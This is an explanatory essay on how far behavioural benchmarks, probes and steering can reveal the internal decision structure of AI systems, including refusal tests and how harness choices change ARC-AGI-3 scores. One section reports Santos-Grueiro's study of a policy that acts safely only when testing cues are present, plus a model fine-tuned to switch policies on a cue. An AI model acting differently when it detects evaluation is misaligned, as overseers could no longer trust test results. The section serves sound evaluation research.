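# How far behavioural benchmarks reveal the internal structure of AI systems

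## What the three kinds of test measure

Most of the AI systems that people now talk to or give work to run on language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers, buyers and regulators judge these systems mainly by their outputs. A behavioural test scores what a system outputs or does without looking at its internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes this formally. The evaluator treats the model as a function f and looks only at pairs of an input x and an output f(x), for the inputs in some finite test set, without examining the computation that leads from x to f(x).

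Whether that matters depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. A system has a unified decision-making structure if a single internal process or quantity governs its choices in every task, wording and role. An evaluator who has identified that process or quantity in ten situations has some grounds for predicting what the system will choose in an eleventh. If the choices come instead from many separate habits, each tied to its own sort of prompt, the first ten results don't provide those grounds.

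### One assistant, three tests

Take an assistant that manages a small office's budget. It reads invoices, makes transfers and decides what to buy.

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and the score is the share that the system gets right. One task might be to total fourteen invoices. According to *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), a position paper from the company Evolutionairy AI, a language model can reach a correct answer through robust reasoning, a memorised pattern, retrieval of something similar from its training, a search with an outside tool, or coincidence. The assistant would get full marks in every case. This doesn't matter to an office that only needs the total, but it is a problem when someone treats the score as evidence of how the assistant does sums. Whether the score supports that reading is a question of construct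 validity, the degree to which a test measures the property people say it measures.

A refusal test is a safety test that combines harmful requests, which the system should decline, with harmless ones, which it should answer. For example, the system should decline to pay a supplier that doesn't exist and record the payment as printing costs, but it should explain how fake-supplier fraud works to someone whose staff need to learn to spot it. It can make two different errors, complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The essay *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* explains that the test needs harmless requests because a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones alone.

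The evaluator learns which of these particular requests the assistant accepts and which it refuses. The assistant may have declined the transfer because its processing detected the deception, or because the message contained the word "fake". One correct refusal is consistent with both explanations, and the evaluator needs further requests, worded to distinguish them, to favour either. According to *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), most existing safety benchmarks also stop after a single exchange, so they don't show how the assistant responds to an insistent manager's fifth message.

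The remaining kind of test needs no answer key. For example, an assistant has 100 dollars a month to spend on coffee and paper. In March, coffee costs 2 dollars a bag and paper 1 dollar a ream, and the assistant buys 40 bags and 20 reams. In April the prices swap, and it buys 20 bags and 40 reams. Each basket costs exactly 100 dollars in its own month, and neither looks odd alone. But in each month, the assistant could have bought the other month's basket for only 80 dollars. If more supplies are better than fewer, its March choice ranks the March basket strictly above the April one, and its April choice ranks it strictly below. No fixed ranking of baskets can produce both choices.

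These purchases violate a condition that economists call the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Under GARP, if a chain of choices ranks one basket at least as high as another, the buyer must never have bought the second basket when the first was strictly cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if maximising some utility function would have produced every purchase. A utility function assigns numbers to baskets, with higher numbers for preferred ones. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using theorems of this type to evaluate AI systems because the evaluator needs only the system's answers. Evaluators can also measure how badly a system fails. The coffee and paper purchases score 0.8 on a standard index where 1 means fully consistent, because the contradiction disappears only when the evaluator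 disregards savings of up to a fifth of the budget.

Real experiments are similar. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a model divides 100 points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds, at exchange rates that change each round, and one account, drawn at random, pays out. The same idea applies to stated probabilities. If an assistant gives a 60 per cent chance that a bill will arrive late and a 60 per cent chance that it will arrive on time, then by those figures it should pay 1.20 dollars for a pair of bets that returns exactly one dollar.

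Passing such a test shows little, because many utility functions will usually fit the same purchases and the test does not measure whether any of them is sensible. For example, an assistant that spends the whole budget on coffee every month would pass because its choices are consistent.

### A family of tests without a settled name

Here, "process-level coherence test" means any test of whether the choices, steps or internal states behind a system's outputs fit together across cases, rather than whether each output is correct or permitted. The term is not established. Some of these tests, such as choice experiments like the coffee budget, are still behavioural, since the evaluator sees only what the assistant buys.

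Other tests in this family come closer to measuring internals. *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026) proposes a measure called "process-outcome alignment", which checks whether a system's written reasoning matches its answers and whether the pattern holds when somebody rephrases the problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) falls between behavioural and internal measurement. Its method treats the model's raw internal score for each option on a menu as an index of utility where those scores can be inspected, and estimates preferences from the choices alone where they cannot. The tests in this family furthest from behaviour measure the network's internal numbers.

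*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by matching processes, which the paper compares on seven features. Two office assistants with identical purchase records are weakly equivalent, whatever goes on inside them.

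The word "coherence" doesn't reliably indicate what a test measures. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses it to mean evenness of ability across cognitive domains. An assistant with excellent arithmetic and a very poor memory would score badly on that measure even if no two of its choices conflicted.

### From text to activations and back

To look past outputs, an evaluator needs to know what there is to look at. A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a component called attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at "transfer" can come to reflect a "fraudulent" three words earlier. Another component, the multilayer perceptron, then reworks the numbers at each position separately. Neither overwrites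 what was there before. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic of a layer is

new numbers = old numbers + attention's output + perceptron's output

and so the lists work as a running total to which every layer contributes. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a token. That token joins the text, and the model repeats the process for the next one.

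The numbers in a model's activations are not labelled "price" or "risk of fraud". A linear probe is a simple way to test whether such a property can be read from them. Suppose the office assistant has chosen between thousands of pairs of possible purchases, and the evaluator has used those choices to fit a number for how strongly the assistant favours each purchase. The evaluator records the activations x while the model processes a description of each purchase, then looks for weights w and a constant b such that w·x + b is close to the fitted number. The probe has worked if the same w and b also predict the numbers for purchases left out of the fitting. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with choices between tasks instead of purchases.

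A working probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that a network can retain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe can detect something merely correlated with the property, as price might be with preference. One safeguard is to fit a second probe to randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's success is due more to the flexibility of the method than to the activations.

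Steering tests cause and effect more directly. The evaluator changes the activations along a chosen direction w, often the probe's weights, by replacing x with x + αw, where α sets the strength of the push. If the assistant now picks the coffee machine more often, and an equally large push in a random direction has no such effect, then the chosen direction influences what the assistant picks. This doesn't show how the model normally makes the choice, since one push can disturb several features at once. Probing and steering both require access to the activations, which outside evaluators of commercial systems often don't have.

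### Three things "unified" can mean

The claim that a system's decision-making is unified may mean that all its choices fit one ranking. It may mean that the system uses a single internal quantity, something like overall worth, whenever it chooses. Or it may mean that the system keeps the same goal across tasks and across personas, which are characters or roles that a language model adopts. Some of these claims can be true of a system while others are false.

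A system's choices can fit a single ranking even if the system never computes a single quantity to rank the options by. For example, an office assistant might choose a printer supplier by checking first for a price under 500 dollars, then for delivery this week, then for recycled materials. At each check it drops the suppliers that fail, unless all of them fail, in which case it moves on to the next check. Arden is cheap and recycled but slow, Boyle is cheap and quick but not recycled, and Crane is quick and recycled but expensive. The price check removes Crane, the delivery check removes Arden, and Boyle gets the order. The assistant would make the same choice if it gave each supplier 4 points for passing on price, 2 for delivery and 1 for materials, then picked the highest total, since Arden would have 5 points, Boyle 6 and Crane 3. The two methods agree for any selection of suppliers,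 because passing an earlier check earns more points than passing all the later ones together.

The example generalises. *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) proves that anyone who chooses by checklist chooses as if maximising a preference ranking. Twenty yes-or-no checks are enough to distinguish a million grades of preference. Economists have always been careful to say "as if". *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), which applies GARP to consumers' daily spending, notes that a perfectly consistent shopper is not consciously maximising anything. There are formal results on how much further choices alone could narrow down the process behind them.

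A checklist is a single procedure, but it may not be a single structure, because its three checks might sit in separate parts of the network that share only the list of suppliers still in the running. If the activations record the three facts separately, a probe that adds them with weights 4, 2 and 1 will still recover the ranking exactly, although the assistant never computes that total. Steering along those weights could also change the choice, since it pushes on all three facts together. To tell whether the assistant uses a single quantity or three separate facts, the evaluator would have to intervene on each fact separately.

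A model can also make all its choices using one quantity without having one goal. An assistant might compute a single number for the worth of each purchase and always buy whatever has the highest. It could compute high numbers for cheap things when prompted to act as a thrifty treasurer, and for expensive things when prompted to act as the host of a lavish client dinner. Gilg and colleagues' definition of an "evaluative representation" allows for this. They mean a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. It must predict what the model prefers and shift when the model's preferences shift, and steering along it must change what the model chooses. One shared direction could meet all three conditions in both roles, even though the treasurer prefers cheap purchases and the host prefers expensive ones.

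Choice experiments mostly avoid this problem. Andrews recommends giving the system one fixed role within each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. Inconsistencies caused by rewording the same problem still count against the system. Fixing the role is a fair way to test for a single ranking, but a pass shows only that the system is consistent as the treasurer or as the host, not that it pursues one goal in both roles. The difficulty comes from the classical theory behind the method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this theory presumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, whereas for a language model the prompt has to stand in for the budget and the generated text for the basket. The assumption of a single agent is a natural starting point for people, but whether it holds for a language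 model is part of what the evaluator is trying to find out.

| Test | What the evaluator observes | What stays unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | Whether each answer is correct | How the system reached it |
| Refusal test | Which requests the system declines and which it answers | What set off the refusal; later turns, if the test stops after one |
| Coherence test on choices | Whether the choices fit one ranking | Whether the system computes any such ranking; its choices in other roles |
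| Coherence test on written steps | Whether the stated reasoning matches the answer | Whether those steps produced the answer |
| Linear probe | Whether a weighted sum of activations predicts a property | Whether the model uses that information |
| Steering | Whether a push along one direction changes the choice | Whether the direction is one quantity or several; the rest of the mechanism |

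## What behaviour can settle in principle

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation as well as a person does by looking up every reply in a list. He meant the example to refute a definition of intelligence inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The definition counts a system as intelligent, meaning capable of thought at all, if it can give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

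### A machine that looks everything up

English has finitely many words, and a person can type only so much in an hour, so only finitely many hour-long typed conversations are possible. Block imagines a very large team of programmers who list the conversations in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies in character, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up.

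The machine has a sensible reply ready for anything, so it meets the definition, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but you can't judge from them how well he plays.

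Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He claims only that at least one way of producing the right replies doesn't count as intelligent. He doesn't say what kind of processing intelligence requires, and he accepts that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent.

The machine also bears on unified decision-making. If the programmers gave Aunt Bertha firm and consistent tastes, the machine's choices would all fit one ranking, as the checklist's did. But nothing in the machine compares options, because the programmers made all the comparisons in advance.

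### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences and assumes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the size doesn't matter, because the definition is a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample refutes such a claim.

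Someone who uses conversation as evidence has more reason to care about a lookup table's size. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports a reply along these lines by Copeland and Proudfoot. They read Turing as claiming only that whatever does well in his test in the actual world thinks, so a table too big to exist is not a counterexample. Another reply is to change the definition to require that a system respond sensibly without its computing needs exploding as the conversation gets longer. Block points out that this concedes his argument, since it adds a condition on what happens inside the system.

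That condition is useful to an evaluator because no network that anyone could build has room for 10^1500 conversations, so a network that replies sensibly to whatever people ask can't be using Block's method. Behaviour and size together rule out this one internal structure but leave many others. Block suggests one, a smaller table combined with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords like "father". The size argument also fails when the test is a fixed list of questions, because a table that answers 1,000 benchmark questions needs only 1,000 rows.

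McDermott attacks a different part of the argument. If cognitive scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, another program could automatically transform it into a table that gives the same replies, and programmers would not have to think up any of them. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we grant the original, because the table is the same program after extreme optimisation. If he is right, nobody can dismiss the table as unintelligent just because looking things up is a trivial operation. This may defend the Turing test, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know how a system reaches its choices, because the original program and the table would still produce the same replies in very different ways.

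### Two policies that agree on every test

Block's machine matches a person on every possible input. Real evaluations cover far fewer inputs, so two systems can match on all of them much more easily. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives this a formal definition. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis θ about a system's alignment, meaning whether it follows the goals or rules that people intend, specifies its policy in every situation, tested or not. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation E if

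P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D that E could produce.

A hypothesis is not identifiable under an evaluation E if a rival hypothesis predicts the same distribution of results from E. Running E more times can't show which of the two is true.

His worked example is an agent that has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping into lava. The evaluator tests it on 1,000 layouts, all of which have blue guardrails around the bridge. After the test, the guardrails are there only half the time. One policy avoids the lava everywhere. The other checks the guardrail density, takes the safe path if it is above 0.9, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps.

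Santos-Grueiro simulated 100,000 episodes for each policy in each setting. In the test layouts, the careful policy failed in nine episodes (0.009 per cent) and the shortcut policy in eight (0.008 per cent). In the later layouts, the careful policy failed in 0.024 per cent of episodes and the shortcut policy in 48.381 per cent. About half of those layouts lack guardrails, so the shortcut policy must have failed almost every time guardrails were missing.

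He also describes a policy that relies on the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. That policy would pass the test too. So even an evaluator who knew that the agent would later fall into the lava wouldn't know whether it was trying to take a shorter route or couldn't see where the bridge was.

The theorem that generalises the example assumes that the evaluator observes a finite set of histories, that some possible policies respond to cues correlated with being tested, and that at least two hypotheses agree on every tested history but differ elsewhere. The proof is short because the last assumption already contains most of the conclusion, which is that the evaluator can't be certain which hypothesis is true. The theorem doesn't give the probability that a particular system has a shortcut policy.

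Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model on about 1,500 examples and got it to switch between two policies according to a cue in its instructions. Training can therefore produce conditional rules, like "avoid lava if there are guardrails", even if it favours simpler ones, like "avoid lava". But the examples explicitly taught the model to switch, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a model that behaves differently when tested.

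### What a causal model can rule out

A finite test alone cannot support firm conclusions about untested situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) draws stronger conclusions by assuming more about the agent.

Bellot and colleagues begin by attributing a structural causal model to the agent. The model consists of variables, a rule that computes each variable from some of the others and from hidden factors, and probabilities for the hidden factors. To work out the effect of setting a variable by hand, one replaces its rule with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged. The variables include the agent's decision, the information it has when it decides, and a utility Y between 0 and 1 that measures how well things turn out. Bellot and colleagues intend the model to track the agent's behaviour, and they make no claim about the agent's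 internal architecture.

Several assumptions then link the model to what an observer can see:

- The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model.
- The utility that the observer records is the one that the agent maximises.
- The observer has data on what happens after each available decision, so the agent must have tried all of them.
- The agent is "grounded", which means that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watches it.

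Grounding might be reasonable for an agent that learned in that environment by trial and error.

The running example is a medical system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Hidden factors divide the patients into five equally common types. A blood-pressure marker is naturally 1 for types 1 and 4, and 0 for the rest. If the system moves to a group of patients who all take a second drug that fixes the marker at 1, nothing changes for types 1 and 4. For types 2, 3 and 5, the observer has no data on what either treatment does when the marker is 1, so models can differ on those outcomes. The two models below both fit the original data perfectly. Each cell gives the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

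| Patient type | Good outcome in the original setting? | Marker fixed at 1, model A | Marker fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share with a good outcome | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

In the original setting, treatment 1 is the better choice under both models. Once the marker is fixed at 1, an agent with model A chooses treatment 1 and an agent with model B chooses treatment 0. An observer who has watched the agent only in the original setting can't tell which treatment it will choose after this change.

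Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability for an agent in a new situation. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative under every model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions except one.

The medical system isn't even weakly predictable. Types 1 and 4 make up 40 per cent of patients. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 only for type 4, so treatment 1 is certain to help at least 40 per cent of all patients and treatment 0 at least 20 per cent. The data don't determine how the other 60 per cent would respond. If they all benefit only from treatment 0, treatment 1 is 40 points behind (40 against 80). If they all benefit only from treatment 1, it is 80 points ahead (100 against 20). The data therefore narrow the possible difference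 from between −100 and +100 points to between −40 and +80, but that range still includes zero.

The general condition follows the same reasoning. When the agent has no other information about the patient and the outcome is simply good or bad, an observer can rule out treatment d* if, for some other treatment d,

P_d(good outcome and marker = 1) > P_d*(good outcome and marker = 1) + P(marker ≠ 1).

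The left side counts only the good outcomes already seen at the new marker value. The right side also assumes that d* would help every patient whom nobody has observed at that value. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients naturally had the marker at 1. Suppose also that patients who had the marker at 1 and did well made up 80 per cent of everyone given treatment 1, but 20 per cent of everyone given treatment 0. In the new setting, at most 30 per cent of patients could then do well on treatment 0, while at least 80 per cent would do well on treatment 1. The observer could therefore rule out treatment 0, and because there are only two options, the agent would also be strongly predictable.

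An observer can predict an agent's decisions in a new situation well if that situation was already common in the environment where the agent was observed. Watching the agent in several environments further narrows the range of decisions it might make. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that the mechanism behind some variable has changed, but not how it changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is from before the change.

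Behaviour cannot settle some properties of the attributed model, even in the original environment. One is whether the agent's decisions are fair according to its own model, meaning that the model predicts the same utility for a person as it would if that person had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that the range of differences in predicted utility consistent with the data always includes zero and is always one unit wide, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. An observer therefore cannot conclude from behaviour that the model treats the groups unequally, or that it treats them almost equally.

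They also loosen the assumptions. If the agent's predictions may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the worst case for treatment 1 goes from 40 points behind to 55. If the agent maximises its own internal notion of health, which agrees with at least 90 per cent of the good outcomes that the observer records, the worst case is 64 points behind. If the observer doesn't know how the agent's notion of health relates to the recorded outcomes, the worst case is 100 points behind, and the observer cannot tell from behaviour which treatment the agent will choose.

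The method assumes that the agent maximises a single utility, which is close to assuming that it has a unified decision-making structure, so the method can't also provide evidence of that structure. If the agent is really a collection of separate habits, it could make a decision that an observer had used the method to rule out.

### What general competence implies

Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General Agents Contain World Models* that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works if the agent can achieve many different goals there, including goals with many steps, nearly as often as the best possible agent would.

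The environment must have finitely many states, and the agent must be able to observe them fully. The probability of moving from one state to another after a given action must not change over time, the agent must have at least two actions, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent's success rate must also stay above a fixed fraction of the best achievable rate for every goal up to a certain length in a large family.

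The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a warehouse robot might face a button that opens a door some fraction of the time. The evaluator asks the robot to turn left or right, then press the button 100 times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When the button is fairly reliable, a competent robot turns right if k is 10 and left if k is 95. If it switches near k = 70, the evaluator can infer just from which way it turns that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives a full table of the environment's probabilities. The estimates become more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often. The guarantee does not hold for an agent that is competent only at one-step goals.

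This is real information about the agent, obtained from behaviour alone. But "contain" here means that the probabilities follow from the policy. The theorem doesn't establish that the network stores them in one place, or in any form that a probe could read. A lookup table that gave the same first turns would yield the same probabilities, since the procedure uses only those turns. The theorem also shows nothing about the agent's own goals, because the evaluator supplies every goal. An agent could have an excellent model of its surroundings without any single quantity governing how it uses that model. It's also not obvious that the assumptions fit a language model in conversation with a person, whose state of mind it can't fully observe.

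### Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody can build Block's machine, and the two lava policies behave differently once someone removes the guardrails. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two real, small neural networks that produce effectively the same output for every input.

Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The finished picture is therefore the network's complete behaviour.

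One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images at a time and picked the parents of the next generation. An algorithm then altered the networks that drew them, sometimes by adding neurons. Visitors didn't need a target in mind, and someone bred an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layered design random weights and trained it by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, until it drew the skull too.

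Every neuron in these networks also produces a number for each pixel, so we can display its activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the network uses only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network shows no symmetry until its output layer. Its 12 earlier layers are a patchwork of patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

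Kumar and colleagues showed the consequences of this difference by varying single weights over a range and redrawing the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, but the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, similar changes warped the picture and nearly always broke its symmetry. They call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network holds what should be one piece of information, such as the shape shared by the two halves of the face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent interfere with each other.

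Kumar and colleagues checked some alternative explanations. The disorder might have come from looking at neurons one by one when the meaningful features were combinations of neurons, but changing the weights along random directions gave the same contrast. The pattern also held with a more standard type of neuron and for two other Picbreeder images. They chose the published pictures to show both networks at their best, and released the complete set so that others can check it.

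A network trained to draw one picture may not be representative of a language model. The trained skull network was given the right colour for every pixel, and nothing in its training rewarded reuse. A language model must handle a huge variety of text with a limited number of weights, so it might gain much more from learning to add once and using the same mechanism everywhere. The evolved network also differed from the trained one in growing gradually, under human selection and without a fixed target, and the experiment doesn't isolate which of these differences produced its tidy interior. Kumar and colleagues call their analogy with language models imperfect, and they don't claim that gradient descent must always lead to this kind of disorder.

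The objection weakens any claim about how common fractured representations are in large models, but it doesn't affect the more basic result. Two networks gave the same outputs over their whole range of inputs, yet one was much closer to having a single mechanism for each feature. If behaviour can't reveal this difference in a network whose entire behaviour fits in one picture, there is little reason to expect it to do so automatically in a larger one.

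### What a failed test refutes

Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They asked it how many things a person has if they own 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 all three times. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered 10 all three times. They conclude that the model used different mechanisms for adding different objects.

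Six trials on an old model are not much evidence, but the form of the argument is sound. If the model had one adding procedure that received only the numbers and always gave the same result for the same numbers, it would give the same answer to both questions. The answers differ, so that hypothesis is false. The model could still have a single adding procedure and sometimes pass it the wrong numbers when the text is about poultry. The failed test refutes a specific claim about structure, together with the assumptions the evaluator used to derive a prediction from it.

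Now suppose that a newer model answers 9 both times. We would expect this from a single adding procedure, but also from two separate procedures that both work, or from a model that has memorised many small sums. Kumar and colleagues note that behavioural hints of fracture fade or disappear as models get larger, and they argue that the fracture itself may remain. The skull shows that this is possible, so more questions of this kind could not refute their view about large models. The evidence would have to come from inside the networks.

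Tests of consistent choice have the same asymmetry. The coffee and paper purchases rule out a fixed ranking of baskets if more supplies were always better and the assistant's situation was the same in both months. Purchases that never conflict might come from one internal quantity, a checklist, or a table that somebody else filled in. Santos-Grueiro makes a similar point about red teaming, the practice of searching for inputs that make a system misbehave. Red teaming can find failures but can't certify that there are none.

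A passed test still rules out every hypothesis that predicted a failure, so how informative it is depends on whether any of those hypotheses were plausible. An evaluator would learn almost nothing about whether the agent takes shortcuts from another thousand grids with guardrails, because both policies pass them. A single grid without guardrails would nearly always separate the two policies. No input separates the two skull networks, so the evaluator has to look at their neurons or change their weights to tell them apart.

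## Capability benchmarks

A benchmark score is a count of successes. If an AI office assistant totals 93 of 100 invoices correctly, the evaluator knows how that version performed on those invoices with those prompts and tools. Someone who concludes that the assistant can do arithmetic is generalising to invoices outside the test, and needs evidence beyond the score.

### One model, two scores

A model's benchmark score depends partly on the software that connects it to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the objects do and how to win. A language model only turns text into more text, so evaluators need software, called a harness, that shows it each frame, passes its moves to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play it can see.

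When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The lower score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they fit in the context window.

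The two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The 62.7 per cent is from the "max" setting and the 99.9 per cent from "high". ARC Prize ran every combination:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
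| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the choice of harness changes Astra's score by at least 36 points. It also changes what an evaluator would conclude about reasoning. In the Standard column, Astra's success appears to depend heavily on how much it reasons, although oddly it does better with no reasoning than with a little. In the Provider Adapter column, effort makes almost no difference.

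OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a harness can have such a large effect, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a list of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

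The harness was deleting much of whatever understanding of the game Sol had built up. Before that explanation came out, readers could have taken Sol's low score as evidence that the network can't build up such an understanding over many turns. The same difficulty arose with GPT-3's chickens and ducks, where a wrong answer was evidence against a single adding procedure only if that procedure had received the right numbers.

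It isn't obvious which harness is fairer. ARC Prize says that the Standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions and the adapter is for testing how well a model does with its maker's own tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built to solve the benchmark. He concedes that this makes comparisons between companies less even. Mixing the two kinds of result is clearly a mistake, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

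ARC-AGI-3 gives more information about process than most benchmarks because its scoring depends partly on how many actions a player needs. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. This is evidence against the explanation that it succeeds by trying moves until something works. ARC Prize reads Astra's notes as evidence that it builds compact symbolic models of the games. One note records the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west.

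The notes are suggestive, but they are also outputs, and counting actions can't show whether the notes guided the moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes the symbolic models, which he has advocated for nearly a decade. He also says that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that he is disappointed to know so little about how the system works.

### How well benchmarks measure what they name

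The makers of most benchmarks claim that the scores measure a general property, such as reasoning, coding ability or harmlessness. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles introducing language model benchmarks to find out how well the makers support such claims.

The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, checked against human judgements on 50 articles, cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, the experts recorded the phenomenon it was supposed to measure, the task used to represent that phenomenon, the metric that scored the task, and the claims the benchmark's makers based on the results. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers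 to grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one.

Some of these judgements are hard to make. Reviewers coded 46 of the articles twice, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is roughly chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore a better guide to which faults are common than to their exact rates.

Nearly every article had a weakness. About a fifth did not define what they were measuring, and 47.8 per cent of the definitions given were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Easily available data supplied all the items in 12.3 per cent of benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0 per cent. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in the rest a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference. Just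 over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

| Recommendation | Example or reason |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | If "agentic capability" includes recognising what a user wants and producing structured output, score each separately |
| Measure only that phenomenon | A model may know the answer and lose the mark for failing to put it in the required format |
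| Choose representative items | An exam that bans calculators has numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so it won't predict results on larger numbers |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Old questions may already be in a model's training text |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions back, and check whether models have seen the others |
| Compare models statistically | Report the sample size and the uncertainty of each score |
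| Analyse the errors | Check whether failures come from the phenomenon or from something else |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explain each step from the definition to the final claim |

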